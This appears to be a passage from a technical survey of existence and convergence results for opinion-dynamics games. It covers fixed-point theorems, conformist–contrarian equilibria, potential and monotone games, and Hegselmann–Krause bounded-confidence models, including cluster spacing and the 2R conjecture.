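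Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can be proved for a triangle by cutting it into many small triangles. Each point is a mixture of the three corners, with shares that add up to 1, so if the map moves a point, at least one of its shares falls. Each corner of the small triangles is labelled with a share that falls there. Sperner's lemma then guarantees that some small triangle has all three labels. As the small triangles shrink, a sequence of fully labelled ones closes in on a point where, because the map is continuous, none of the three shares rises. Since the shares always add up to 1, the map leaves that point fixed. The same argument works in any finite number of dimensions, and so for any finite number of agents.

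In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to maps that can assign several points to one, as the best-response map does when several replies tie for best. The set of best replies to each profile must be non-empty and convex, and the map must have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of profiles converges and best replies to them also converge, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting profile. One can prove the theorem by choosing a best reply at each point of a fine grid, interpolating between these replies, applying Brouwer's theorem and then refining the grid.

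Gerard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg brought this to games with a continuum of options in 1952. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, restated here for costs, a game with finitely many players has a pure Nash equilibrium if

- each agent's set of possible opinions is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex
- each agent's cost is continuous in the whole profile
- each agent's cost is quasiconvex in its own opinion, so that as the agent moves along the scale, its cost never falls again once it has risen

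These premises imply the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. A continuous cost on a closed and bounded set has a minimum, so a best response exists. If two opinions tie for the lowest cost, quasiconvexity implies that every opinion between them has the same cost, so the set of best responses is convex. Because the cost is continuous, the best-response map has a closed graph.

The theorem covers every opinion game on the scale from 0 to 1 in which the cost of each disagreement is the distance raised to a power of 1 or more. Powers and weights may differ between pairs, and influence may run in only one direction. The theorem also allows mild hostility, since an agent's cost in the quadratic game stays convex with some negative weights as long as 1 plus the sum of its weights is at least zero. It does not cover powers below 1, because the total cost then has a local minimum at every neighbour's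 opinion.

The theorem gives no method for finding the equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem and its extensions have no constructive proof, meaning one that builds the fixed point step by step. The economist Yasuhito Tanaka instead uses Sperner's lemma to prove constructively that games with continuous strategies and quasiconcave payoffs have approximate equilibria.

### A conformist and a contrarian

Suppose a conformist chooses an opinion x and a contrarian chooses an opinion y, both from 0 to 1. The conformist wants to match the contrarian, who wants to differ, so the conformist's cost is (x − y)² and the contrarian's is −(x − y)².

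The game between the conformist and the contrarian has no pure equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium the conformist would match the contrarian, so x = y and the contrarian's cost would be 0. But the contrarian could then lower its cost to −1/4 or less by moving to the farther end of the scale, which is always at least 1/2 away. If the two take turns playing their best responses from (0, 1), the profile moves to (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and back to (0, 1), and the cycle repeats forever.

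The contrarian's cost violates the quasiconvexity premise because it rises until y reaches x and then falls. The contrarian's best response is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2. When x is 1/2, both 0 and 1 are best responses but nothing between them is, so the set of best responses is not convex.

There is an equilibrium if the agents may randomise. The conformist stays at 1/2 and the contrarian tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1. The conformist's expected cost is then

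x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2 = 1/4 + (x − 1/2)²

which is lowest at 1/2. Against an opinion of 1/2, the contrarian's cost is −(1/2 − y)², which is lowest at 0 and at 1. It equals −1/4 at both, so the contrarian is content to toss the coin. The coin has to be fair because the conformist's best response is the contrarian's average opinion, and any other odds would draw it away from 1/2. The same numbers describe a crowd of conformists in the middle of the scale facing a crowd of contrarians who have split evenly between the two ends.

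Randomising restores convexity, since any mixture of best responses is also a best response. But a random opinion on a continuous scale is a probability distribution over infinitely many values, and the set of such distributions is infinite-dimensional, so Kakutani's original theorem does not apply. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the theorem to such spaces and deduced that continuous games have Nash equilibria. A mixed equilibrium therefore exists whenever the sets of opinions are closed and bounded and the costs are continuous, even if the costs are not convex.

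Zheng (2021) outlines a proof in *Game Theory* that replaces the scale with a finite grid, applies Nash's theorem to the resulting game, and then refines the grid. For example, if the only opinions are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the conformist cannot choose 1/2 and mixes evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, while the contrarian still chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. With steps of 1/101, the conformist mixes between 50/101 and 51/101. As the grid becomes finer, the two opinions it mixes between converge to 1/2.

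### Opinions without limits

If both agents can choose any real number, the contrarian can always lower its cost by moving further from the conformist's opinion, so it has no best response. There is not even an approximate equilibrium, because the contrarian's possible gain has no upper limit.

An intrinsic opinion can hold the contrarian back. If its cost is (y − s)² − w(y − x)², it has a best response when w is less than 1 and none when w is greater than 1. In *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents*, the restraint comes from limited resources. The agents discuss how much money or time to spend on something, and agent i's cost is

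wᵢ(zᵢ − pᵢ)²/2 + aᵢ₁(zᵢ − z₁)²/2 + … + aᵢₙ(zᵢ − zₙ)²/2 + zᵢ⁴/(4rᵢ)

Here pᵢ is agent i's preferred opinion, wᵢ is the weight it gives to that preference, and rᵢ is its resources. The influence weight aᵢₖ is positive if k is a friend and negative if k is an enemy. The fourth-power term eventually outgrows all the others, so a best response always exists, and every run ends up within fixed bounds.

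The cost may still fail to be quasiconvex. It curves downwards wherever zᵢ² is less than

τᵢ = (rᵢ/3) × (total size of enemies' weights − total of friends' weights − wᵢ)

A profile can be a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains from a small move, only if zᵢ² is at least τᵢ for every agent, because an agent with zᵢ² below τᵢ is not at even a local minimum of its cost. If some agent's opinion eventually stays within a distance ηᵢ of zero in every run, and τᵢ is greater than ηᵢ², no local Nash equilibrium exists. If τᵢ is zero or negative for every agent, all the costs are convex, and the fixed points of the dynamics are exactly the Nash equilibria. There is only one equilibrium, and every run converges to it, if each agent's wᵢ is more than twice the total size of its enemies' weights.

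Opinions can settle in a game that has no pure equilibrium. Let a contrarian with opinion z₁ and a conformist with opinion z₂ both have a preferred opinion of 0, with wᵢ = rᵢ = 1. The contrarian gives the conformist a weight of −2, and the conformist gives the contrarian a weight of 3. If each follows continuous gradient descent on its own cost, the only fixed point is (0, 0), and every run converges to it. But against z₂ = 0 the contrarian's cost is z₁⁴/4 − z₁²/2, which has a local maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and 1, so the contrarian would gain by jumping to either minimum. It stays at 0 because whenever it moves away, the conformist follows quickly enough to push it back.

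A less responsive conformist may not manage this. Two agents in this model can oscillate forever only if both influence weights are non-zero, at least one is negative, and the sum of the influence weights and the two wᵢ is negative. In the example the sum is 3. Wankhede, Mandal and Tallapragada simulated an earlier version of the model with conformity weights of −10 and +10 in *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents with Heterogeneous Resources*, and the pair's opinions kept oscillating.

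### Potential functions

A potential function is a single quantity that changes in the same direction as an agent's cost whenever that agent alone changes its strategy. An exact potential also changes by the same amount. If there are finitely many strategy profiles, one of them has the lowest potential, and it is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that could lower its cost by changing only its own strategy would also lower the potential. A continuous potential on a closed and bounded set of profiles also has a minimum, so an equilibrium exists in that case too.

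This argument does not require convexity. If two contrarians both have the cost −(x − y)², that cost is itself a potential, and its minimum points, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are equilibria. The conformist and the contrarian have no potential, because it would have to fall at every step of their cycle and yet return to its starting value. The method also works for some models in which agents ignore opinions that differ from their own by more than a confidence bound.

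In *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games*, Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre study agents who must choose 0 or 1, as voters in a referendum do, although their intrinsic opinions can be anywhere between. The set of two opinions is not convex, so the theorem of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg does not apply. The costs are those of the quadratic game, with influence that is the same in both directions. An exact potential is

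Φ(x) = (x₁ − s₁)² + … + (xₙ − sₙ)² + D(x)

where D(x) is the total weight of the links whose two ends disagree. When one agent switches, only its own squared term and its own links change, and Φ contains both exactly as the agent's cost does. This fails if two neighbours give each other different weights.

Agent i prefers 1 when its neighbours at 1 have a combined weight above the threshold Wᵢ/2 + 1/2 − sᵢ, where Wᵢ is the total weight of its links. The intrinsic opinion sᵢ moves this threshold at most 1/2 away from Wᵢ/2. When the links are heavy, the equilibrium therefore depends mostly on what the neighbours do.

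The potential also limits how bad the best equilibrium can be. The total cost is Φ + D because it counts each disagreement twice, so it is at most 2Φ. The profile with the lowest potential therefore costs at most twice the optimum. A star network can come close to this limit. Suppose the centre and one of its 100 neighbours have intrinsic opinion 0, the other 99 neighbours have intrinsic opinion 1, and each link has weight 1/100. In the only equilibrium, everyone expresses their intrinsic opinion and the total cost is 1.98. If the centre switched to 1, the total would be 1.02. When every link has a weight of at least 1, the optimum is an equilibrium.

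### How long the agents take

If agents switch one at a time, and only when switching lowers their cost, the potential falls with every switch. No profile can recur, so the agents must reach an equilibrium. The number of switches depends on how much the potential falls each time.

When every link has a weight of 1, agents who switch to their best responses one at a time reach an equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps. Some switches gain very little. For example, an agent with as many neighbours at 0 as at 1 and an intrinsic opinion of 0.5001 gains only 0.0002 by switching to 1. Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre therefore replace each intrinsic opinion with 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, chosen so that every agent has the same best responses as in the original game. In the new game, each switch lowers the potential by at least 1/2. The potential lies between 0 and the number of links plus the number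 of agents, so 100 agents who are all neighbours make at most 10,100 switches, whatever the order.

For general weights, the bound grows with the largest weight, with the square of the number of agents, and by a factor of ten for each decimal place in the weights. Part of this dependence is unavoidable. Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre build a chain of six-agent groups in which every agent has the intrinsic opinion 1/2 and each group's links are much lighter than those of the group before. When one group switches off, one of its members flips on and off twice, which makes the next group switch on and off twice, so the number of cycles doubles from group to group. With 20 groups, or 121 agents, the last group goes through more than half a million cycles. The example relies on an order of moves chosen to produce this many cycles, and whether a random order could take as long is an open question.

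Approximate equilibria are easier to reach. If agents move only when they gain more than ε, they stop after at most (W + n)/ε moves, where W is the total weight of all links and n is the number of agents. The published theorem has log(1/ε) in place of 1/ε, but this cannot be right because it contradicts the exponentially long runs in the same paper.

People also make mistakes, which logit dynamics models by having a randomly chosen agent pick each opinion with a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost). A larger β means fewer mistakes. Over time, the probability of finding the group in profile x becomes proportional to e^(−βΦ(x)). Agents keep changing their opinions, but if β is large, the group spends most of its time in profiles where the potential Φ is low.

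The time needed to approach this distribution depends on β and on the network. If β multiplied by the largest weight and the largest number of neighbours is at most 1, the time grows only like n log n for n agents. For larger β, the upper bound is exponential in β times the network's cutwidth. If the agents are placed in a line, each gap between adjacent positions is crossed by links with some total weight. The cutwidth is the smallest value that the largest of these totals can take over all orderings of the agents. With unit weights it is 2 for a ring of 100 agents and 2,500 if all 100 are linked to each other. A tightly connected group that has settled on one opinion can take extremely long to move to the other, even if the two are equally good.

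### Best responses that rise together

Alfred Tarski's fixed point theorem states that any monotone (order-preserving) map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. It requires neither continuity nor convexity. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Profiles of opinions between 0 and 1 form a complete lattice if we order them agent by agent, so that one profile is at least as high as another when each agent's opinion is at least as high.

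To prove that a fixed point exists, let f be the monotone map and let u be the least upper bound of all profiles x with x ≤ f(x). For each of these, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is also an upper bound and u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is one of the profiles that u bounds. Hence f(u) ≤ u, and the two are equal. On a single scale from 0 to 1, a monotone map can jump only upwards, so its graph cannot pass from above the diagonal to below it without meeting the diagonal.

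The fixed points form a complete lattice, so a game with monotone best responses has a highest and a lowest equilibrium. Conformity makes best responses monotone even when influence runs one way, a case that potential functions usually cannot handle. Two contrarians also have monotone best responses if we measure one agent's opinion from the opposite end of the scale. This does not work for a conformist and a contrarian, because reversing either scale makes the contrarian's best response increase but the conformist's decrease.

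In finite opinion games with n agents, monotonicity gives a much faster route to equilibrium than the potential does. Suppose everyone starts at 0 and only those who prefer 1 may switch. Each switch makes 1 more attractive to the others, so nobody wants to switch back, and the process ends after at most n switches.

Berenbrink, Hoefer and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Median Aggregation*, apply the same idea to agents who see their neighbours' opinions and also the median opinion of the whole population, as if from a poll. Each agent minimises a weighted sum of its distances from its intrinsic opinion, each neighbour's opinion and the median. Distances are not squared, so the best response is a weighted median, a value with at most half the total weight on either side. If other agents raise their opinions, an agent's highest and lowest best responses do not fall.

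These costs are continuous and convex, so the theorem of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg already guarantees an equilibrium. Monotonicity adds information about the set of equilibria. Berenbrink and colleagues prove that the equilibria between the lowest and highest initial opinions form a complete lattice. They also describe the equilibria reachable by best responses from a given starting profile as a complete lattice, and they give an algorithm for its highest and lowest members. To find the highest, the algorithm lets agents move only upward, with the one aiming highest going first, until nobody wants to move up. It then lets them move only downward, with the one aiming lowest going first. Each agent moves at most once in each phase. Reversing the phases gives the lowest reachable equilibrium.

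Berenbrink and colleagues design a network like a knockout tournament, in which any of k different initial opinions can become the final median, depending on the order of updates. The k agents who start with these opinions are strongly linked in pairs. Whichever member of a pair updates first copies the other, so the pairs alone allow 2^(k/2) outcomes. Further layers of agents pass an opinion down to a large group that determines the median.

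Giving the poll more weight reduces this dependence on order. If all agents increase their weight on the median by the same whole number, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest increase that gives every reachable equilibrium the same median. Deciding whether a given number of agents could achieve the same result by raising their weights is NP-complete.

### Equilibria despite jumps in cost

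The social power games of Wang and colleagues always have a pure equilibrium, even though their payoffs are discontinuous. Each agent divides a budget of stubbornness among parallel discussions, such as the committees of the UN climate talks, and opinions in each discussion follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Each agent aims to maximise its total social power across the discussions. Its power in one discussion is the average weight of its initial opinion in everyone's final opinions.

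If all agents give equal weight to everyone, themselves included, the formula for the final opinions reduces agent i's power in a discussion to

θᵢ / (θ₁ + … + θₙ)

where the θ values are the agents' stubbornness in that discussion. An agent that is the only stubborn one has a power of 1, however slight its stubbornness. If it drops to zero, the group settles on the plain average and its power jumps to 1/n.

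This jump can leave an agent without a best response. Suppose A and B each have a budget of 1 for two discussions, and B spends everything on the first. A can win the second with a tiny amount and spend the rest on the first. A does better the smaller this amount is, but much worse if it is zero, so A has no best choice. Splitting both budgets evenly is still an equilibrium. Each agent then has a total power of 1. An agent that changes its split to t and 1 − t gets t/(t + 1/2) + (1 − t)/(3/2 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2. Wang and colleagues prove that an even split is an equilibrium whenever all the discussions have the same network.

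For different networks, the proof first requires every agent to have stubbornness at least a small δ > 0 in each discussion. This removes the jumps in the costs, and since the costs are convex, the standard theorem gives an equilibrium. In any such equilibrium, each discussion has at least one agent whose stubbornness exceeds a fixed positive number that does not depend on δ, because otherwise some agent would gain by being more stubborn. As δ shrinks to zero, the equilibria therefore stay away from the points where the costs jump, and any accumulation point is an equilibrium of the original game.

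Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, find equilibria in another game with jumps without using a limit. Agents start with independent, unbiased estimates of some quantity and then follow DeGroot's averaging rule. Each agent chooses its self-confidence, the weight from 0 to 1 it puts on its own current opinion, to make its final estimate as accurate as possible. Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and B's self-confidence is 1. A ends up with B's initial estimate if its own self-confidence is below 1, and keeps its own initial estimate if it is exactly 1. When B's initial estimate is more accurate, A's best responses are all the values below 1. This set is not closed, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

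Como and colleagues solve for the equilibria directly. In every strict equilibrium, where any change by one agent would make its own estimate worse, the agents reach a consensus that weights each initial estimate by the inverse of its variance. If A's estimate has variance 1 and B's has variance 4, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5, and the consensus has variance 4/5, the lowest possible for a weighted average of the two. If randomly chosen agents best-respond one at a time, they converge to the set of these equilibria from any starting point.

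## Equal confidence bounds and opinion clusters

In the averaging models so far, influence weights don't depend on how far apart two agents' opinions are. In bounded-confidence models, each agent ignores everyone whose opinion differs from its own by more than its confidence bound, so who influences whom can change from round to round. We first assume that all agents have the same bound, ε.

Ulrich Krause proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1997, and he and Rainer Hegselmann popularised it in 2002. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, every agent moves at the same time to the average of all opinions within ε of its own, including its own. Write mᵢ for the number of agents that agent i hears, itself included. Then

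xᵢ(t + 1) = (sum of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε) / mᵢ(t)

Suppose four agents have opinions (0, 0.2, 0.4, 1) and a bound of 0.25. The agent at 0 hears itself and the agent at 0.2, so it moves to their average, 0.1. The agent at 0.2 hears the lowest three and stays where it is. The agent at 0.4 moves to 0.3, and the agent at 1 hears only itself and stays put. The new profile is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1). The lowest three are now all within 0.25 of one another, so each moves to their average, and the profile becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1). Nothing changes after that. The run ends with two opinion clusters, groups of agents who end up with the same opinion, one of which has a single member.

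In the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule from 2000, as given by Li, Scaglione and colleagues (2013) in *Consensus, Polarization and Clustering of Opinions in Social Networks*, two agents i and j meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than the bound, xᵢ becomes xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ) and xⱼ becomes xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ), where the mixing parameter μ is greater than 0 and at most 1/2. If they differ by more, neither opinion changes.

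Each Deffuant–Weisbuch meeting leaves the population's average opinion unchanged, but a Hegselmann–Krause round can change it. With a bound of 0.25, for example, one Hegselmann–Krause round moves the average of (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4) from 0.25 to about 0.254. When two agents a distance d apart influence each other in a Deffuant–Weisbuch meeting, the sum of all squared opinions falls by 2μ(1 − μ)d². Because that sum cannot go below zero, the values of d² over all such meetings have a finite total, so late in a run agents influence each other only if they already almost agree.

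The order of meetings can change which agents end up together. Suppose opinions again start at (0, 0.2, 0.4, 1), with μ = 1/2. If the agents at 0 and 0.2 meet first, they settle at 0.1, out of reach of the agent at 0.4. If the agents at 0.2 and 0.4 meet first, they settle at 0.3, out of reach of the agent at 0. Both orders give three clusters, whereas the Hegselmann–Krause rule gives two. With μ = 1/10 and the same two pairs meeting alternately, the middle agent stays within reach of the other two, and all three converge to 0.2.

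### Fixed points of a rule that jumps

The Hegselmann–Krause rule is not continuous. With a bound of 0.25, two agents at 0 and 0.25 both move to 0.125, but if the second agent starts at 0.2501, neither moves. An arbitrarily small change in one starting opinion can thus change each agent's next opinion by about 0.125. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map, so it does not guarantee a fixed point here.

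Fixed points still exist, because every consensus is one. A profile is also a fixed point if every two agents either hold the same opinion or differ by more than ε, since each agent then considers only opinions equal to its own.

If the number of agents is finite, every fixed point consists of clusters of agreeing agents, with different clusters more than ε apart. As under DeGroot's rule, everyone that the agent with the lowest opinion hears at a fixed point must agree with it. All other agents are more than ε above this group and cannot hear it, so the same argument applies to the lowest of them, and so on until no agents are left. In several dimensions, where an opinion is a point such as a pair of views on taxes and spending, the argument starts instead with an agent at a corner of the smallest convex set containing all the opinions.

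With infinitely many agents the argument fails, because there may be no lowest opinion. Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity*, point out that if the bound is 1 and one agent sits at every multiple of 1/2, nobody moves, because each agent's neighbours have opinions that average to its own. Yet adjacent agents are only half the bound apart. They also construct populations that never settle. In one, the bound is 1 and there is 1 agent at 3/4, 1 at 6/4, 4 at 9/4, 7 at 12/4, 19 at 15/4 and so on, where each count is the previous one plus three times the one before that. Every agent then moves up by 3/8 in every round.

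### Why every finite run stops

For finitely many agents with equal bounds, every Hegselmann–Krause run reaches a fixed point after a finite number of rounds. The proof uses the sum over all pairs of agents, each pair counted once,

V = sum of min((xᵢ − xⱼ)², ε²)

In the run above, V falls from 0.33 to 0.2475 to 0.1875. It never reaches zero, because each pair of agents in different clusters contributes ε².

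Write Δᵢ for the distance agent i moves in a round, with a minus sign if it moves down. The differences xⱼ − xᵢ over the agents i hears then add up to mᵢΔᵢ. A pair out of contact contributes ε² before the round and at most ε² after it. A pair in contact contributes its squared distance before the round and at most its new squared distance afterwards. So V changes by at most the sum, over pairs in contact, of

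2(xᵢ − xⱼ)(Δᵢ − Δⱼ) + (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)²

Because the bounds are equal, contact is mutual, and each pair counts in both agents' averages. Collecting the first term agent by agent gives −2(m₁Δ₁² + … + mₙΔₙ²). The second term is never more than 2Δᵢ² + 2Δⱼ², and agent i is in contact with mᵢ − 1 others, so these terms add up to at most 2((m₁ − 1)Δ₁² + … + (mₙ − 1)Δₙ²). Adding the two shows that V falls by at least

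2(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)

in every round. Blondel and colleagues carry out the same calculation for a continuum of agents. It breaks down when bounds are unequal, because one agent can then hear another without being heard, and *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (2026) constructs a variant of the model that ends in a repeating cycle.

It remains to show that the falls in V cannot become ever smaller. Suppose that in some round every agent moves less than ε/n². The distances from the lowest agent to those it hears then add up to less than ε/n, so each of those agents is within ε/n of it. Call the lowest agent and those it hears the lowest group, and let z be the highest of them. Then z cannot hear anyone outside the group. Such an agent would be more than ε above the lowest agent, and so more than ε − ε/n above z. At most n − 2 agents are below z, each by less than ε/n.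 The differences that z averages would therefore add up to more than ε − ε/n − (n − 2)ε/n = ε/n, and z would move by more than ε/n², which contradicts the assumption.

The lowest group is therefore cut off from everyone above it. Its members listen to the whole group and no one else, so they all move to the same opinion in this round. The same argument applies to each higher group in turn. The profile after this round is a fixed point.

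So in every round except possibly the last, some agent moves at least ε/n², and V falls by at least 2ε²/n⁴. Since V starts below n²ε²/2, the run ends after at most n⁶/4 + 1 rounds. For four agents the bound is 1,025 rounds, and the example took two.

### How many rounds it takes

More careful arguments give much better bounds. With opinions on a single scale, the worst case for n agents takes at most on the order of n³ rounds and at least on the order of n². According to Koglin and colleagues, these were still the best known bounds in November 2026. The lower bound comes from *A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate* (2014), which uses a slowly converging starting profile called a dumbbell, with two heavy clusters joined by a chain of single agents. Simulations suggest that a dumbbell with k agents in each cluster and about k in the chain needs about k²/4 rounds. Such profiles are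 unusual, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2015) report in *Noisy Hegselmann-Krause Systems* that the number of rounds in computer simulations typically grows no faster than the number of agents.

A large group moves slowly when only a few agents link it to others. For example, let the confidence bound be 1, and put 500 agents at 0.1, 500 at 1.9 and one at 1. The two groups cannot hear each other, but both hear the agent in the middle, who stays at 1. Each round multiplies each group's distance from the middle by 500/501, so it takes 295 rounds before the groups are close enough to hear each other. Everyone then moves to 1 in a single step. With larger groups the wait grows without limit, even if the starting opinions and confidence bound stay the same, so any bound on the number of rounds must depend on the number of agents.

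In several dimensions the early bounds were enormous, and it took several papers to bring them down:

| Work | Upper bound on the number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Bernard Chazelle's first bound | n to a power proportional to n |
| *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System* (2012) | order n¹⁰d² in d dimensions |
| Etesami and Başar (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Hegselmann-Krause Model for Opinion Dynamics in Finite Dimensions* | n⁸ + n, whatever the dimension |
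| Martinsson (2015), in *An improved energy argument for the Hegselmann-Krause model* | order n⁴, whatever the dimension |

In 2025, Shirzadi and colleagues still listed the last of these as the best known. Agents evenly spaced on a circle attain the best lower bound, which is again of order n².

Martinsson improves the bound from n⁸ to n⁴ with a better estimate of how fast V falls. In each round V falls by at least 1 − λ² times the part of it that comes from pairs in contact, where λ measures how much disagreement one round of averaging can leave on the current network. Let D be the largest number of links on the shortest chain between any two connected agents. Long chains slow averaging, so 1 − λ² may be as small as order 1/(n²D). But two consecutive links on a shortest chain together span more than ε, since otherwise the chain could skip the agent between them, so the part of V from pairs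 in contact is at least of order Dε². The factors of D cancel, and V falls by at least order ε²/n² in each round unless two agents with different opinions merge, which can happen at most n − 1 times. V starts at no more than order n²ε², so there can be at most order n⁴ rounds. In the dumbbell, V falls this slowly for order n² rounds, so a better bound will need more than a sharper estimate of the fall in a single round.

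### The game behind one-at-a-time updating

The Hegselmann–Krause rule contains no payoffs. Etesami and Başar supply some for the version in which agents update one at a time. Agent i's payoff is

Uᵢ = (n − 1)ε² − [min(|xᵢ − x₁|², ε²) + … + min(|xᵢ − xₙ|², ε²)]

They describe it as a game of road building. A government gives each player ε² for every road the player could build to another player, and takes the money back if the player doesn't build the road. A road costs the square of its length, so players only build roads up to length ε.

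This is a potential game. When agent i alone moves, only the terms of V that appear in its own payoff change, so V falls by exactly the amount that Uᵢ rises. Etesami and Başar use the sum of all payoffs as their potential, which changes by twice as much.

They also say that moving to the average is the agent's best response, and that the Nash equilibria of the game are exactly the fixed points of the rule. Neither is true if an agent can choose any opinion. Moving to the average minimises the squared distances to the agents that i hears at present, with i's own old opinion counted as one of them. A true best response differs in two ways:

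- An agent has no reason to stay close to its own old opinion. If there are only two agents, at 0 and 0.2, the best response of either is to copy the other, but the rule moves it only halfway.
- An agent may do better by leaving its neighbours for others. In the profile (0, 0.2, 0.4, 1), the rule takes the agent at 0.4 to 0.3, which lowers the bracketed sum in its payoff from 0.165 to 0.135. At 0.1, between the two lowest agents, the sum would be only 0.0825.

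The final profile (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1) is not a Nash equilibrium of the full game, because the agent at 1 has a payoff of 0 and could raise it to 0.1875 by jumping to 0.2. More generally, an agent that leaves a cluster of size a for one of size b gains (b − a + 1)ε². Whenever there are two clusters, a member of the smaller one gains by jumping to the other, and if they are the same size, a member of either does. The only Nash equilibria over all opinions are therefore the consensus profiles. The fixed points with several clusters are equilibria in the weaker sense that no agent can gain if it must treat the set of agents it listens to as given. That assumption may be more realistic for people who never seriously consider distant views, but the payoffs alone do not imply it.

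The potential argument still holds after this correction. If an agent that hears m agents, including itself, moves a distance Δ to their average, its payoff rises by at least (m + 1)Δ², so V still falls with every move. But the moves may never end, because two agents that hear each other and take turns moving halve the distance between them each time and never meet. Etesami and Başar therefore count the updates until all agents are in clusters narrower than some small δ and more than ε apart. If a randomly chosen agent moves at each step, their upper bound on the expected number of updates is 2n⁹(ε/δ)². Koglin and colleagues cite a later upper bound of order n⁵ + n³(ε/δ)², and a lower bound of order n⁴ when ε/δ is constant.

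### How far apart the clusters are

Final clusters must be more than ε apart, but they are usually much further apart. When Blondel and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with opinions spread over a scale ten confidence bounds wide, neighbouring clusters ended up much more than one bound apart. On a scale that extends infinitely in one direction, the distance was about 2.2 bounds. The 2R conjecture, where R is the confidence bound, states that if many agents start with opinions spread uniformly over an interval, the final clusters are roughly 2R apart.

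Clustering starts at the ends of the scale. When opinions are spread uniformly, an agent in the interior hears as many opinions above its own as below and does not move, while an agent at the end hears opinions on one side only and moves inwards by half the confidence bound. The opinions near the end bunch together and separate from the rest, leaving a new end where the process repeats.

Blondel and colleagues explain part of the spacing by asking which fixed points survive the arrival of one more agent with a tiny weight. If two clusters are less than two bounds apart, a newcomer between them may hear both. It moves to their weighted average, which is closer to the heavier cluster. If it can still hear the lighter one from there, it goes on pulling both clusters together until they merge, however small its weight. Measured in bounds, this cannot happen if the distance between the clusters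 is greater than

1 + (weight of the lighter cluster) / (weight of the heavier cluster)

and for two equal clusters a distance of exactly 2 is also enough. In one simulation, clusters of 153 and 598 agents settled 1.61 bounds apart, which is stable because the minimum is 1.26. In another, 501 agents ended in two clusters 1.40 bounds apart, just short of the 1.44 needed. When the researchers drew 5,001 agents from the same distribution, two clusters formed at first, but a few agents left between them drew them together. They conjecture that the probability of reaching a stable fixed point tends to 1 as the number of agents grows.

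Wang, Li and colleagues take another route, using a version of the model with noise and a very large population. They start from a perfectly uniform spread of opinions and add a small ripple. Without noise, a ripple of wavelength ℓ grows at a rate proportional to

(sin s)/s − cos s, where s = 2πR/ℓ

The growth rate is largest at s ≈ 2.74, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 2.29R. The fastest-growing ripple should set the distance between clusters, and its wavelength is close to the 2.2R spacing found in simulations.

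The number of clusters can fall as agents become more closed-minded. In Jan Lorenz's 2006 simulations, large numbers of evenly spaced opinions between 0 and 1 reach consensus when the confidence bound is above about 0.191, split into three clusters between 0.176 and 0.191, and reach consensus again between 0.146 and 0.176. Near the lower end of that last range, two large groups first form slightly more than a bound apart, and a few agents between them slowly pull them together. De Vos, Grabisch and Rusinowska study this non-monotonic pattern analytically and by simulation in *When social networks polarize* (2026).

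Simulations show consensus on wider scales than the proofs cover. Blondel and colleagues prove that a large odd number of evenly spaced agents reach consensus if the scale is less than 23/6, or about 3.83, confidence bounds wide. After two rounds, every opinion is at least 11/12 of a bound from either end of the scale, apart from an error that vanishes as the number of agents grows. By symmetry the middle agent never moves, and on a scale this short everyone is then within one bound of it, so a second cluster cannot form. In their simulations, a second cluster appears only at a width of about 5.1 bounds.

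*The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann–Krause Model* (Dey, Etesami and Gopalan, 2025) presents a proof of the conjecture for the average gap. The paper places infinitely many agents at random along an infinite opinion scale, with an average of λ agents per interval one confidence bound long. According to its theorem, the average gap between final clusters is 2 + 1/λ times the confidence bound, and this multiple approaches 2 as the agents become denser.

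The theorem is false as stated. If λ = 1 and the agents are scattered by a Poisson process, each gap between neighbours exceeds one bound with probability 1/e. Agents on either side of such a gap never hear each other, so there are at least 1/e clusters per bound-length, and the average gap between clusters is at most e ≈ 2.72 bounds, not the 3 given by the theorem. The proof treats 2λ + 1 as the expected size of a whole connected group, but in a Poisson scatter it is the expected number of agents within one bound of a typical agent, and connected groups can be chains that reach much further. The average gap might still tend to 2 at high densities, but this proof does not establish it.

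Dey and colleagues also state a stronger version, which they leave open. In the limit of high density, the clusters would form a randomly positioned regular grid, exactly two bounds apart, with the same share of agents in each cluster. They support it with a simulation on a scale 30 bounds wide. The simulated spacing of 2.2 bounds counts against it, as does a larger simulation. Blondel and colleagues ran a million agents on a scale 1,000 bounds wide and found some gaps as small as 1.5 bounds and others as large as 4. They caution that numerical errors may have caused some of that irregularity.

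### Opinions tied to actions and communities

People often see what others do without knowing what they think. Song, Fontan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence*, give each agent a private opinion and a public action, both between 0 and 1. An agent first averages its own opinion with all the actions of others that are within ε of that opinion. It then chooses as its action

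φ × (its new opinion) + (1 − φ) × (the group's average action in the previous round)

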